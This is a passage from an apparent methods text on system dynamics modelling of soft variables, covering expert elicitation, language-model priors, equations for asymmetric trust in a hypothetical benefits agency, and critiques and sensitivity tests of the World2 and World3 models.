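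Six experts then drew the curve from irritation to lost sales. They estimated the average situation first, drawing a vertical bar where they couldn't agree on one value, then the extremes and the points between. They chose an S-shape because mild irritation loses few sales and even furious customers often stay when moving their money is expensive. In later workshops, managers had to predict each result before the model ran, and when a result surprised them, they went back to the assumptions.

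The bank later used the tool in several dozen decisions. That shows the curve was usable, and the participants trusted it, but Akkermans reports no comparison with the customers who actually left. Such a check should have been possible, since a bank's records show who closes an account. Part of the curve's shape also comes from the scale. The five levels are only ranked, so splitting level 4 in two would stretch the S without any change in customer behavior. This does little harm as long as people rate each branch using the same five descriptions, but the steepness can't be read as a fact about irritation.

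A later project in Thamesmead, London, got few values from the experts it consulted remotely. In *Dealing with soft variables and data scarcity*, Pluchinotta, Zhou and Zimmermann (2024) modelled why residents do or don't use the area's natural spaces. Most of the main variables were soft, such as how safe people feel. The team listed about 40 items that needed numbers, and about 25 still lacked them after a quick search of publications and datasets. They sent forms to 11 academic experts, estimating that each form would take 60 to 90 minutes. Five experts replied, mostly pointing to relevant papers instead of giving values.

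Local stakeholders were also reluctant. In workshops they would have preferred the team to tell them the numbers, which did not exist. The team helped by explaining that an estimate was better than nothing and that they would compare it with other sources. They also ran the model with rough values to see which numbers mattered, then concentrated on those. The process took just over a year.

In the finished model, better access and safer design did little by themselves, while involving residents in design, together with the extra maintenance this requires, did more. Pluchinotta and colleagues do not consider the size of these effects reliable, but they value the result because it made organisations with different aims more willing to look into that combination. They advise starting with published data, using forms where data run short, and keeping workshops and meetings for what remains. Their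 own experience suggests being careful with the forms. Ford and Sterman got 23 usable estimates from seven short meetings with a facilitator, whereas a busy expert filling in a form has no one to help with an unfamiliar question.

### Asking a language model

A language model will give a number at once, without encouragement, but the number may be overconfident. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Regression Analysis* (Riegler et al., 2025) prompted three models for plausible ranges for the effects in two datasets, one on heart disease and one on the strength of concrete. All three models got the direction of every effect right. When prompted for moderately informative ranges, however, they mostly gave ranges that were too narrow and agreed poorly with the data. Cooke's test questions would expose the same overconfidence in a person.

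The ranges can still be useful. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) used a language model's estimates as the starting point for statistical models that had little data to learn from. This reduced prediction errors substantially compared with starting from no information, and it saved more than six months of data labelling in a study of urinary infections among people with dementia. In that set-up, though, real data arrive later and correct poor estimates, while a table function in a simulation often gets no such correction.

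Both studies concerned effects that researchers have written about at length, and newer models may estimate their own uncertainty better. Nobody has published an overload curve for this agency's reviewers, so a model asked for one would have to extrapolate from studies of other offices, as a consultant would. Its answer deserves the same questions about evidence as the reviewer's 0.35.

The agency can also score the model with Cooke's method, using questions whose answers appear only in the agency's unpublished records. If the model scores well, the agency can add the model's curve and reasons to the discussion of the other three. Running the model fifty times would show how much its answers vary, but it would still count as one expert.

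## Modelling trust that is slow to build and quick to lose

Reviewers at the benefits agency can say how overload affects their checking because they see the effect the same day. Claimants' trust in the agency depends on years of decisions, news stories and rumours, so a model of it needs an equation in which past events affect current trust. Many modellers also want that equation to reflect the common belief that trust takes years to earn and can disappear in a week.

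### Trust and trustworthiness

Suppose the agency asks a random sample of claimants every three months whether they expect it to decide their cases correctly. Trust is then the share who say yes. It behaves as a stock because the share stays the same unless claimants change their minds or people join or leave the rolls.

Trustworthiness is a property of the agency that claimants can only guess at. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, divide it into motives and competence. A trustworthy person is honourable enough not to exploit someone's trust on purpose and competent enough not to do so by accident. The agency can measure its competence by auditing a sample of decisions. Motives are harder to measure, but auditors could check how often the agency corrects a mistake before the claimant appeals.

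Claimants' trust in an agency and the quality of its decisions can change independently. If training raises the share of correct decisions from 0.90 to 0.95, claimants may not notice for a year. If the agency stops publishing its error rate, trust may rise while decisions get worse. More trust isn't always better, either. *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019) describes military operators who trust an automated system too much and stop checking it, and others who trust it too little and override most of its decisions. Relying on a system is also different from trusting it, so reliance on AI advice needs its own stock in the model.

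*A Feedback Theory of Trust and Confidence in Government* links trust to how a government behaves and confidence to the results it gets. By that definition, the agency's question measures confidence, and asking whether the agency would admit a mistake would come closer to measuring trust. An accurate agency that hid its few errors could do well on the first question and badly on the second.

### The trust equation

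The usual equation moves trust towards the level that the evidence indicates:

change in trust per year = (level the evidence indicates − trust) ÷ adjustment time

Indicated trust is the level trust would reach if claimants kept seeing what they see now. The adjustment time is how long trust takes to close about 63 percent of the gap between its current and indicated levels. To make trust slow to build and quick to lose, the modeller uses a long adjustment time when indicated trust is above current trust and a short one when it is below. Suppose current trust is 0.5 and the adjustment times are 5 years and 0.5 years. Trust then rises at 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06 a year if indicated trust is 0.8, and falls at 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 a year if it is 0.2.

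Now suppose that claimants see mostly sound decisions for nine months of every year, and the evidence indicates 0.8. For the other three months, newspapers report a batch of AI errors, and the evidence indicates 0.2. (These numbers are invented, like the agency.) Over a year the evidence averages 0.65. If trust also starts at 0.65, the first year goes like this:

after nine good months: 0.8 − (0.8 − 0.65) × e^(−0.75 ÷ 5) = 0.67

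after three bad months: 0.2 + (0.67 − 0.2) × e^(−0.25 ÷ 0.5) = 0.49

Trust ends the second year at 0.40 and the third at 0.35. It settles into a cycle between about 0.31 and 0.37, far below the average of the evidence.

Unequal adjustment times cause the whole gap. Trust averages 0.65 whether both times are 5 years or both are half a year, though it moves between 0.64 and 0.66 in the first case and between 0.53 and 0.74 in the second. When the times differ, trust settles near an average of the two evidence levels, each weighted by its share of the year divided by its adjustment time. The good months have a weight of 0.75 ÷ 5 = 0.15 and the bad months 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, which gives (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ 0.65 = 0.34.

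The ratio between the two times also affects what the agency should do. The agency could improve its good months, so that the evidence in them indicates 0.9, or cut its bad months from three a year to one.

| Where trust settles, on average | Losses as fast as gains | Losses 1.5 times as fast | Losses 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Good months improve from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
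| One bad month a year instead of three | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

If trust falls as fast as it builds, the two policies do about equally well, and the agency can choose the cheaper one. If it falls ten times as fast, improving the good months is almost worthless. The agency therefore needs a rough estimate of this ratio before it spends money.

Claimant turnover also affects average trust. If a fifth of claimants are new each year and arrive with a trust of 0.6, they add a flow of 0.2 × (0.6 − trust), and trust in the tenfold case settles near 0.40 instead of 0.34. It is higher because some of the people who remembered the agency's errors have left, not because anyone has forgiven it.

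### Testing the asymmetry

The asymmetry principle holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Its usual source is *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), which uses data from a survey that Slovic later archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). Respondents read 45 news events about a fictitious nuclear power plant and judged how much each one, on its own, would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers.

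Slovic's original article reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, give the averages for all the ratings, on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news averaged −4.73 and good news +3.07, so bad news had about 1.5 times the effect. The most damaging events included falsified records and employees drunk on the job. The good news that helped most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant, which would give neighbours power over it.

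That ratio supports an asymmetry, but a much smaller one than the tenfold figure in the worked example. It is also a weak basis for an adjustment time, because respondents rated how far their trust would move, not how long the change would last. The good and bad events weren't matched for seriousness either, since falsifying records is worse than keeping good records is admirable.

Many people also disliked nuclear power already, and later researchers suspected that this explained part of the result. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which participants read about the same 12 events, six good and six bad, in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which they viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news did for pharmaceuticals.

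White, Pahl and colleagues (2003), in *Trust in Risky Messages*, also found that people trusted messages about food additives more when the messages fitted what they already thought. In their first study, of 235 people, only those who already had a negative attitude distrusted reassuring messages. In the second, 252 people read about a vitamin, which most people like, and positive messages changed their view of the risk more than negative ones did.

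Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Overall, bad news had more effect than good, but people with clear views for or against the technology mostly read events in line with those views. Among people in the middle, bad news still counted for more, so prior attitudes explain much of the asymmetry but probably not all of it. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, used an experimental survey of 393 student nurses to test how open communication about risks at work affects trust in the people who manage those risks. Their results were also consistent with the asymmetry principle.

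The effect of news on trust also depends on whether it concerns a single event or a policy. Eiser and White sorted Slovic's 45 items into events, such as an accident, and policies, such as careful selection of staff. For events, bad news averaged 5.10 and good news 2.50, a ratio of about 2. For policies, the figures were 4.35 and 3.64, a ratio of 1.2. In a second study designed to test this difference, good and bad policies had effects of almost the same size. An agency that wants to rebuild trust may therefore do better by announcing a rule that binds it, such as a human check on every refusal, than by publicising a case it got right.

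Two surveys in Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), *New Information and Social Trust*, make a single pair of adjustment times hard to defend. People who distrusted the nuclear or food industry reported less trust than others after both good and bad news, and in the nuclear survey they also found bad news more informative than good news. If the ratio between the speed of losses and gains depends on how much people already trust the agency, the same record can lead to two different outcomes. Suppose losses are four times as fast as gains when trust is below 0.5, and half as fast when it is above. With the same nine good months and three bad ones, an agency that starts with low trust settles near 0.46 and one that starts with high trust settles near 0.71. Using one fixed ratio rules out this dependence on starting trust without testing for it.

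Eiser and his colleagues also surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes strongly predicted their later ones. The survey asked about nuclear power in general, not the managers of the local plant, and Chernobyl was in another country. Even so, this small change is very different from a sudden collapse of trust.

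### What long series show

The American National Election Studies have asked Americans since 1958 how much of the time they can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The Pew Research Center combines the answers with those from later polls. The share answering "just about always" or "most of the time" was 73 percent in 1958 and 77 percent in 1964. After Vietnam and Watergate, it was down to 36 percent in 1974 and about a quarter by 1980. It climbed above 40 percent in the mid-1980s, fell to about a fifth in 1994, and rose above half in the weeks after the attacks of September 2001. From 2007 to 2025 it never rose above 30 percent.

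Trust in the US government fell slowly, from 77 to 36 percent over ten years, or about 4 points a year, and it rose about as fast in the early 1980s. But the recoveries stopped well short of the earlier level and didn't last. The fastest change in the series was a rise after September 2001, and people can hardly have learned within a few weeks that their government was more competent. Answers also shift when the White House changes parties, because people tend to trust a government run by their own party.

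A shorter British series challenges the asymmetry principle more directly. James and Marks used the Eurobarometer surveys of 1996, 1999 and 2002 to measure confidence in the companies, universities and governments responsible for biotechnology. Between the first two surveys, a scientist said on television that genetically modified potatoes harmed rats, a laboratory study suggested that pollen from modified maize could kill monarch butterflies, and confidence fell from 40.2 to 34.4 percent. In the next three years it rose to 50.3 percent, almost three times as far as it had fallen. James and Marks suggest that knowledge of science limited the damage, although media coverage had also become less negative after 1999 and no actual harm from the technology had appeared.

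Yet the British figures don't refute the equation with a slow upward adjustment, because a survey measures trust but not the level of trust that the evidence indicates. Trust would rise from 0.34 to 0.50 in three years with an upward adjustment time of 5 years if the evidence indicated about 0.70 throughout, or with an adjustment time of 1 year if it indicated about 0.51. A modeller who has only the survey can't tell which is right. For that, the agency needs a separate record of what claimants saw, such as the share of appeals that succeeded each month and the number of news reports about its errors. It should decide how to convert that record into an indicated level of trust before it looks at the survey figures.

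### Other ways to model trust

Several modellers have built trust into simulations with different equations, and some of the differences are easy to miss. Schwarz and Ewaldt, in *Trust and Distrust in Long-Term Business Relationships*, simulate two people who work together for 208 weeks. Each has a short-run stock called sentiment and a long-run stock called experience, both running from 0 to 2, with 1 as neutral. Each week a person compares the reward they received with the one they expected, and sentiment changes by

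gain = (reward ratio − 1) × readiness to gain trust × (1 − sentiment ÷ 2)

loss = (1 − reward ratio) × readiness to lose trust × sentiment

where the reward ratio is received reward divided by expected reward. Experience then follows sentiment after a delay, and a weighted average of the two affects how much effort the person makes.

The two readiness factors can introduce an asymmetry, and Schwarz and Ewaldt set them differently for trustful and distrustful people, which fits the later findings on prior attitudes. The equations contain a second asymmetry even when the factors are equal. If sentiment is neutral, at 1, a reward 20 percent above expectation is multiplied by 1 − 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, while a reward 20 percent below it is multiplied by 1, so the loss is twice the gain. Gains exceed losses only when sentiment is below about 0.67. A separate erosion flow creates a third asymmetry. It drains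 sentiment when it is above 1 but never raises it when it is below, so if the two people had no dealings, goodwill would fade and a grudge would last forever. That may be realistic, but a modeller who copies the equations should choose it deliberately.

Joyce and Winch's *Building, and Losing, Consumer Trust in B2C E-Business* models customer trust as one stock with three two-way flows, driven by customers' own experiences, what they know about the technology, and problems they imagine. The diagram has no numbers, but it separates direct experience from secondhand information, which a single evidence level combines. A claimant whose own payment was late and a claimant who read about someone else's late payment may change their minds at different speeds. In the model, perceived risk also catches up with actual risk only gradually, so a company can improve for months before its customers find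 out.

Trust in AI that governments use is the subject of Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), *Stability of AI Governance Systems*. In their model, each person's trust in the next period depends on three things: the trust of the people they listen to, their own initial trust, and the current level of controversy about AI. Controversy feeds on earlier controversy and also depends on earlier trust. For one person, the system is stable when

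(1 − a) × (1 − g − h) > c × b

Here a is the weight on other people's trust, g is how much controversy carries over from memory of the past, h is how much current controversy creates further controversy, c is the effect of trust on controversy, and b is the effect of controversy on trust. Lai and colleagues describe a loop in which controversy lowers trust and low trust creates more controversy, until trust collapses.

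Their equations don't produce that loop with the numbers they use. The effect of trust on controversy is positive, so more trust creates more controversy. When they vary h to find the tipping point, they also make b positive, so controversy raises trust. Simulated trust therefore grows without limit past the tipping point. Making both effects negative would match the description without moving the tipping point, because the condition for it depends only on their product.

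A second problem would remain, because the collapse depends almost entirely on how strongly controversies generate further controversy, and the numbers for that are invented. With g at 0.5, the tipping point comes when h is about 0.50, which is where controversy would start to grow without limit even if trust had no effect on it. At typical values from Lai and colleagues' runs (a = 0.65, c = 0.05 and b = 0.03), the trust loop moves the tipping point by less than 0.01. Unlike the simpler equation, their model has people take their trust partly from one another. In their run with an echo chamber, two groups with few links between them settle at different levels of trust.

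Velasco and Funk, in *Institutional Fragility, Breakdown of Trust*, model the social unrest in Chile and allow trust in government to vanish overnight. An effective government earns trust, and trust helps a government to be effective, so a society can be in a good state or a bad one and can switch between them. A stock can't jump like this, but a modeller who wants both slow beliefs and sudden breakdowns can keep trust as a stock and let behaviour change sharply once trust falls below some level, for example when claimants stop sending documents because they think nobody reads them. The agency could ask front-line staff about that level in the same kind of workshop that produced its overload curve.

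### Trust in AI after errors

Experiments with automated advice give the clearest evidence on the equation because researchers control how often the system is right and can ask about trust after every decision. Yu et al. (2019) found that people began with different levels of trust in a simple decision aid, but after a series of interactions their trust moved close to the aid's actual accuracy, as the equation predicts when the evidence stays constant.

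In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, with recommendations from an automated aid, and reported their trust in the aid after each of 40 trials. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did, which supports some asymmetry. Trust fell more after a failure if the participant's final answer was also wrong, and rose more after a success if the participant had first got the answer wrong alone. For the agency, this suggests that an AI error reduces trust less if a reviewer catches it before it reaches the claimant.

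A larger project, *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust During Human-Machine Interactions*, fitted a model to data from 581 people in one experiment and 333 in another. The model has three influences on trust rather than a single evidence level: the latest experience, accumulated trust, and a bias in what the person expects. The second experiment separated misses from false alarms. The same distinction matters for benefits, where wrong refusals and overpayments are both errors but a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay rent.

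In these experiments people usually learn at once whether the system was right, whereas claimants may wait months for an appeal. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) came closer to that situation in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*. They followed 53 people through a visual search task over several weeks and predicted their trust from different kinds of delayed feedback. Where feedback is poor, trust may not follow accuracy at all. The Los Angeles caseworkers who received chatbot suggestions could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones.

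Trust can also fall when nothing has gone wrong. *Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI*, a 2026 system dynamics conference paper, simulates users whose trust in a chatbot rises as they use it more, then levels off or declines as the novelty fades, even though the chatbot's performance doesn't change. The basic equation can't produce this decline when the evidence is constant. To reproduce it, the modeller would have to let the trust level indicated by the evidence fall as users become more familiar with the system. The modeller should have data to support this change, because without data it could be used to explain almost any curve.

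People may also judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

The most relevant experiments for public agencies are in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), in which Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on failures in government services. People were more likely to expect other AI systems to fail after learning of one AI failure than to expect other officials to fail after learning of one official's mistake. They seemed to think of AI systems as much alike. If that holds outside experiments, an error in another department's software would lower trust in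 the benefits agency, and the evidence in the agency's equation would have to include other agencies' scandals. The studies measured what people concluded on reading about a failure but not how long the conclusion lasted, so the agency can't use them to estimate its recovery time.

### Survey answers and justified distrust

The accuracy of a trust model is limited by the survey behind it. If the agency surveys 400 claimants each quarter and trust is 0.35, the difference between two surveys has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, more than the whole yearly swing from 0.31 to 0.37 in the worked example. With 2,000 claimants the margin is about 3 points. An agency that tuned its adjustment times to the smaller survey would mostly be fitting noise. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would also help, because the share who trust the agency can stay constant while many claimants lose trust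 and as many gain it.

Rewording a survey question can change the answers in a way that looks like a change in trust. If the agency replaces "Do you trust us?" with "Do you expect us to decide your case correctly?" and the share answering yes rises from 0.40 to 0.52, it may be that nobody changed their mind. Putting each version to a random half of the respondents in one survey would show how much of the rise came from the wording. People give similar answers about their confidence in parliament, the courts and the police at any one time, but the answers for each institution move differently over the years, so a modeller shouldn't splice them into one series.

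Survey respondents may also answer a different question from the one on the form. Eiser and White report a British survey about the risks of mobile phones in which people rated friends and family highly as sources of information, although they thought they knew more about the risks than their friends did. The researchers suspect that respondents were saying whether they trusted their friends in general.

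Trust is also hard to compare between countries because answering surveys honestly is riskier in some places than in others. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, asked people in China about their support for the regime both directly and through list experiments, in which respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can identify their answer to the sensitive one. Support was about 25 percentage points higher when people were asked directly. If a modeller estimated the effect of good government on trust by comparing such a country with Denmark, the estimate would partly reflect people's fear of answering honestly.

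Even a perfect survey of trust wouldn't show whether that trust is deserved. British officials said for years that there was no evidence that BSE (mad cow disease) could pass from cattle to people. In March 1996 the government announced a possible link to a fatal human brain disease, and beef consumption fell by 40 percent. James and Marks cite the view that the announcement destroyed whatever credibility the government had left. A model that treats this loss of trust only as damage to repair would leave out the fact that the public had learned something true.

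Distrust can also be useful, because people who doubt a decision are more likely to challenge it. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 2,000 claims a month, and 30 percent of those claimants appeal. If an advertising campaign raises trust without improving the decisions, and the appeal rate falls to 20 percent, 200 more wrong refusals go unchallenged every month. The model needs an arrow from trust to appeals as well as one from errors to trust, or the campaign will look like a success.

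## Learning from the world models of the 1970s

It could take the benefits agency ten years to find out whether its equations for trust are any good. Two simulations of the whole world, published in 1971 and 1972, have been available for testing for about fifty years. Both contain guesses about soft quantities, and economists immediately attacked them for it. Researchers have since rerun the later model more than a million times and compared it with half a century of data.

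### World2 and World3

World2 and World3 both came out of the Club of Rome, a group of business people, scientists and officials worried about global problems. Forrester showed the group a first global model at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and published a version called World2 in *World Dynamics* (1971). A team at MIT under Dennis Meadows then built the larger World3. Donella Meadows was the lead author of the team's popular book, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), and the full equations followed in *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World* (1974). World2 has 43 variables and World3 about 150. Both simulate population, capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution as global totals or averages.

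The softest variable in World2 is quality of life. Forrester gave it a value of about 1 for the world of 1970 and calculated it by multiplying the effects of material standard of living, food, crowding and pollution. Each effect has its own table function. The table below shows the function for material standard of living and the curves for that variable's effect on births and deaths.

| Material standard of living (1970 = 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
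|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on quality of life | 0.2 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Multiplier on the birth rate | 1.2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Multiplier on the death rate | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the world becomes twice as rich as in 1970 and eats as well as before, but is 1.5 times as crowded and ten times as polluted. Forrester's curves give multipliers of 1.7 for the wealth, 0.75 for the crowding and 0.85 for the pollution, so quality of life is 1.7 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 1.08, barely above its 1970 value of 1. With a crowding multiplier of 0.9 it would be 1.3, and no survey or statistic from 1970 could have settled which was right. The choice has little effect on the rest of the simulation, because nothing else in World2 depends on the overall score. The model does reuse two of the multipliers to divide capital between farming and other uses.

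World3 has a soft variable that does affect the rest of the model, the number of children people want:

desired family size = 4 children × social norm × response to income

The social norm is a table function of industrial output per person, in 1968 dollars. It is 1.25 at $0, 1 at $200, 0.9 at $400, 0.8 at $600 and 0.75 at $800. The team assumed that norms lag about 20 years behind the economy, so the model uses a delayed figure for output. The response to income is 0.7 when people earn what they have come to expect and 0.85 when they earn 10 percent more. At a delayed output of $400, people who earn what they expected therefore want 4 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 2.5 children, and people who earn 10 percent more want 3.1. The model then adds births to replace children whom parents expect to lose, and allows for how well birth control works.

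This variable easily passes Coyle's test of asking what a value of 0.5 would mean, because its unit is children and a researcher can ask people how many they want.

### How World3 collapses

In the best-known simulation, the "standard run", population and industry grow into the twenty-first century and then fall steeply. The mechanism involves very little psychology. As people use up non-renewable resources, the rest become harder to extract, and industry has to devote more of its capital to getting them. That leaves less capital for producing everything else, including new machines:

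growth of industrial capital = share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital − 1 ÷ lifetime of capital

In the original model, three units of capital produce one unit of output a year when none of the capital is used for extraction, and capital lasts 14 years on average. Suppose industry reinvests 35 percent of its output throughout.

| Resources left | Capital tied up in extraction | Growth of industrial capital per year |
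|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | +3.9% |
| 50% | 10% | +3.4% |
| 40% | 20% | +2.2% |
| 30% | 50% | −1.3% |
| 20% | 70% | −3.6% |

Between 40 and 30 percent, growth turns into decline. Farms and health services then lose the industrial goods they depend on, food runs short and deaths rise. Doubling the initial resources doesn't prevent a collapse. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which industry then grows for longer and excessive pollution causes the collapse instead.

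### Measurement without data

The Yale economist William Nordhaus objected in *World dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973) that in World2 "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies". In an interview for *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), he also complained that World2 made population grow faster as people became richer, while almost every empirical study found the opposite. He said the model left out technical progress, although output per unit of input had risen by 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century. He also objected that it had no prices or politics, so nobody in it economised or recycled when something ran short.

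Forrester and two colleagues answered the complaint about population in *The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974). They argued that Nordhaus had compared a single curve with historical data that reflected several influences at once. When they ran the whole model, the link between income and birth rates looked roughly like the real one. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the world models, retells the exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018) and considers the reply decisive.

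World2's own numbers suggest a less one-sided verdict. Under 1970 conditions, births are 4 percent of the population a year and deaths 2.8 percent, so population grows by 1.2 percent. Forrester did make births fall as people got richer (see the table above), but deaths fall faster. At three times the 1970 standard of living, growth is therefore 0.75 × 4 − 0.53 × 2.8 = 1.5 percent. Food has a stronger effect. Doubling food per person multiplies births by 1.6 and halves deaths. A population three times as rich and twice as well fed, with 1970 levels of crowding and pollution, would grow by about 4 percent a year.

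In World2, only crowding and pollution stop a rich, well-fed population from growing fast. Forrester was right that Nordhaus had misread what his chart could show, but Nordhaus had found a real weakness in the model. Canada and Australia are rich, well fed and thinly populated, yet fertility in both has been below replacement level since the 1970s.

Forrester's replies on technology and prices appear in Oltmans's collection. He had counted scientific knowledge as part of capital because both build on themselves, wear out and raise living standards. But as Nordhaus pointed out, if knowledge is part of capital, a society can't learn to get more from the capital it already has. On prices, Forrester said they determine who gets a scarce resource but don't increase the amount in the ground. World2 did include the extra effort of using poorer ores.

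Forrester said that a modeller can represent any so-called intangible by setting up an arbitrary scale, relating it to actual situations and using it consistently. In World2 he set up a scale for quality of life but hardly related it to actual situations, since he didn't describe a society that scores 0.5. He said he had folded most psychological reactions into physical variables to keep the book simple. He expected a fuller model to show new kinds of stress and collapse, but probably not to change the main message.

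Nordhaus's later work has faced the same charge. In an article reproduced in Willer (2023), *Testimony of Chuck Willer*, a submission to the Oregon legislature, the economist Steve Keen examines Nordhaus's 1991 estimate of climate damage. Nordhaus classed 87 percent of US output, including manufacturing and mining, as negligibly affected by climate. This repeats Forrester's zero-effect problem, because Nordhaus assumed almost no damage to most of the economy.

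### The Sussex critique and the 1992 review

In *Models of Doom* (1973), Cole, Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex studied both models in more detail. They criticised many of the data as too thin for the purpose, although, as Resilience points out, they never said that the models had no data. Their strongest argument was that the MIT team had mostly tested technology as large one-off improvements, such as doubling the resources. If use grows by 4 percent a year, it doubles about every 17 years, so a doubled stock lasts only about 17 years longer. The Sussex group instead let resources and pollution control improve by a small percentage every year, which could put off the collapse indefinitely.

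So the outcome depended on whether progress comes in steps or continues, which could not be determined from World3. In a reply included in the American edition, the MIT team traced the disagreement to two images of humanity. In one, human ingenuity exempts people from the limits that bind other species, and in the other it doesn't. This probably explains why the two sides made different assumptions, but it doesn't help in choosing between those assumptions. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) makes a related point about the design of the scenarios, in which every path based on growth, capitalist or socialist, ends in collapse.

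Donella Meadows and her co-authors acknowledged some of the gaps in World3, calling it "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished". They wrote that growth would also depend on peace, social stability, education and employment, which were much harder to assess than physical supplies and which the model could not deal with explicitly. World3 does not include a tested model of social breakdown because the team did not try to build one.

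Twenty years later the team published an updated version, *Beyond the Limits*, which Nordhaus (1992) reviewed in *Lethal Model 2*. He counted seven changes to the model. Several concerned people's behaviour, including lower birth rates and a smaller desired family size to match recent trends. He no longer said the model had no data, and acknowledged that the team had calibrated some equations, such as those for population. He still complained of "arbitrary step functions" and of terms that matched no standard economic definition.

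One of Nordhaus's examples concerned a supposedly hard variable. The book recommended an industrial output of $350 per person a year and said this could give everyone the material comforts of Europe in 1990. Nordhaus took industrial output to mean national income, which made the claim wrong by a factor of 58. Dennis Meadows told him that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but Nordhaus calculated that the claim was still wrong by a factor of 11. Two experts who had corresponded about the model could not agree on what its central economic variable measured, so a variable expressed in dollars may still lack a clear definition.

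The 1992 baseline also projected that food per person would peak in 1994 and fall by 40 percent over the next three decades, and that industrial output per person would peak around 2010. Food supply per person kept rising for at least two decades after 1994, so the first date was wrong. The team had always said that the runs were not exact predictions and that only the shapes mattered. This defence is reasonable as long as somebody can say when a shape would count as wrong, because no year's figures can refute a peak that can always come later.

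### Three parameters and a million runs

Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) tested World3 by changing its constants a little at a time. They found that changing three of them by 10 percent each in 1975 averted the population collapse. The three were the amount of capital needed per unit of output, the share of output that people consume, and the lifetime of industrial capital. The growth formula above shows why such small changes matter so much. Suppose industry needs 10 percent more capital per unit of output, people consume 10 percent more (47.3 percent of output instead of 43), and machines last 12.6 years instead of 14. Reinvestment drops from 35 to 30.7 percent of output, and growth is then

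0.307 × (0.95 ÷ 3.3) − 1 ÷ 12.6 = 0.9 percent a year

instead of 3.9. Growth is the difference between two much larger numbers, so modest errors in each can remove most of it, and slow growth uses up resources slowly. Desired family size was also among the most sensitive constants that Vermeulen and de Jongh identified.

Their result seems to show that the collapse is fragile, but the MIT team reported that it appeared in most of its thousands of runs. Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, tried to measure how often it survives. They gave every input a range based on the data behind it, drew values at random and ran the model a million times. The population figure varied widely. Its standard deviation rose to about 1.5 billion people, or 0.43 times the 1970 population, and the middle 90 percent of runs spanned 3.76 billion people in 2030.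 Yet more than 95 percent of the runs had nearly the same shape as the standard run, with growth followed by decline.

The two results are compatible because Vermeulen and de Jongh moved three constants in chosen directions, and random errors would rarely all fall in those directions. If each constant has a standard deviation of 10 percent, each has a 16 percent chance of being off by at least 10 percent in the direction that slows growth. The chance that all three are off in this way is 0.16³, or about 0.4 percent, if the errors are independent, as Heath and colleagues assume. If one mistaken belief about industry affected all three estimates, the chance would be much higher. A deliberate policy could also move all three constants at once, so the 1976 result may be more useful for learning how to avoid the collapse than for estimating how likely it is.

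Many of the ranges used in the million runs were themselves judgements, which limits what the runs can show about soft variables. A constant based on intuition or a single source got a standard deviation of 15 to 20 percent, and one based on more than three sources got 5 to 10 percent. Heath and colleagues call the values they assigned this way "essentially arbitrary". The ranges for the least known quantities therefore rest on a rule of thumb, and a modeller who had chosen 40 percent for them could have found many more exceptions.

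The runs also barely tested the shapes of the table functions. For each curve, Heath and colleagues drew one random number and moved every point up or down by the same percentage, so the curve still bent in the same places. For example, with an invented standard deviation of 10 percent, a draw one standard deviation above the middle changes the values for the social norm for family size from 1.25, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75 to 1.375, 1.1, 0.99, 0.88 and 0.825.

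Real corrections can change a curve's shape. By the 30-year update of the book, the MIT team had changed this curve to 1.25, 0.94, 0.715, 0.59 and 0.5. The value for the poorest societies is the same and the value for the richest is a third lower. The draws Heath and colleagues used could not have produced the new curve from the old one, because only one end moved. The agency has the same problem with its overload curve. Its experts agree exactly at a load of 1 and disagree more as load rises, so shifting the whole curve would not represent their disagreement.

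### Fitting the model to fifty years of data

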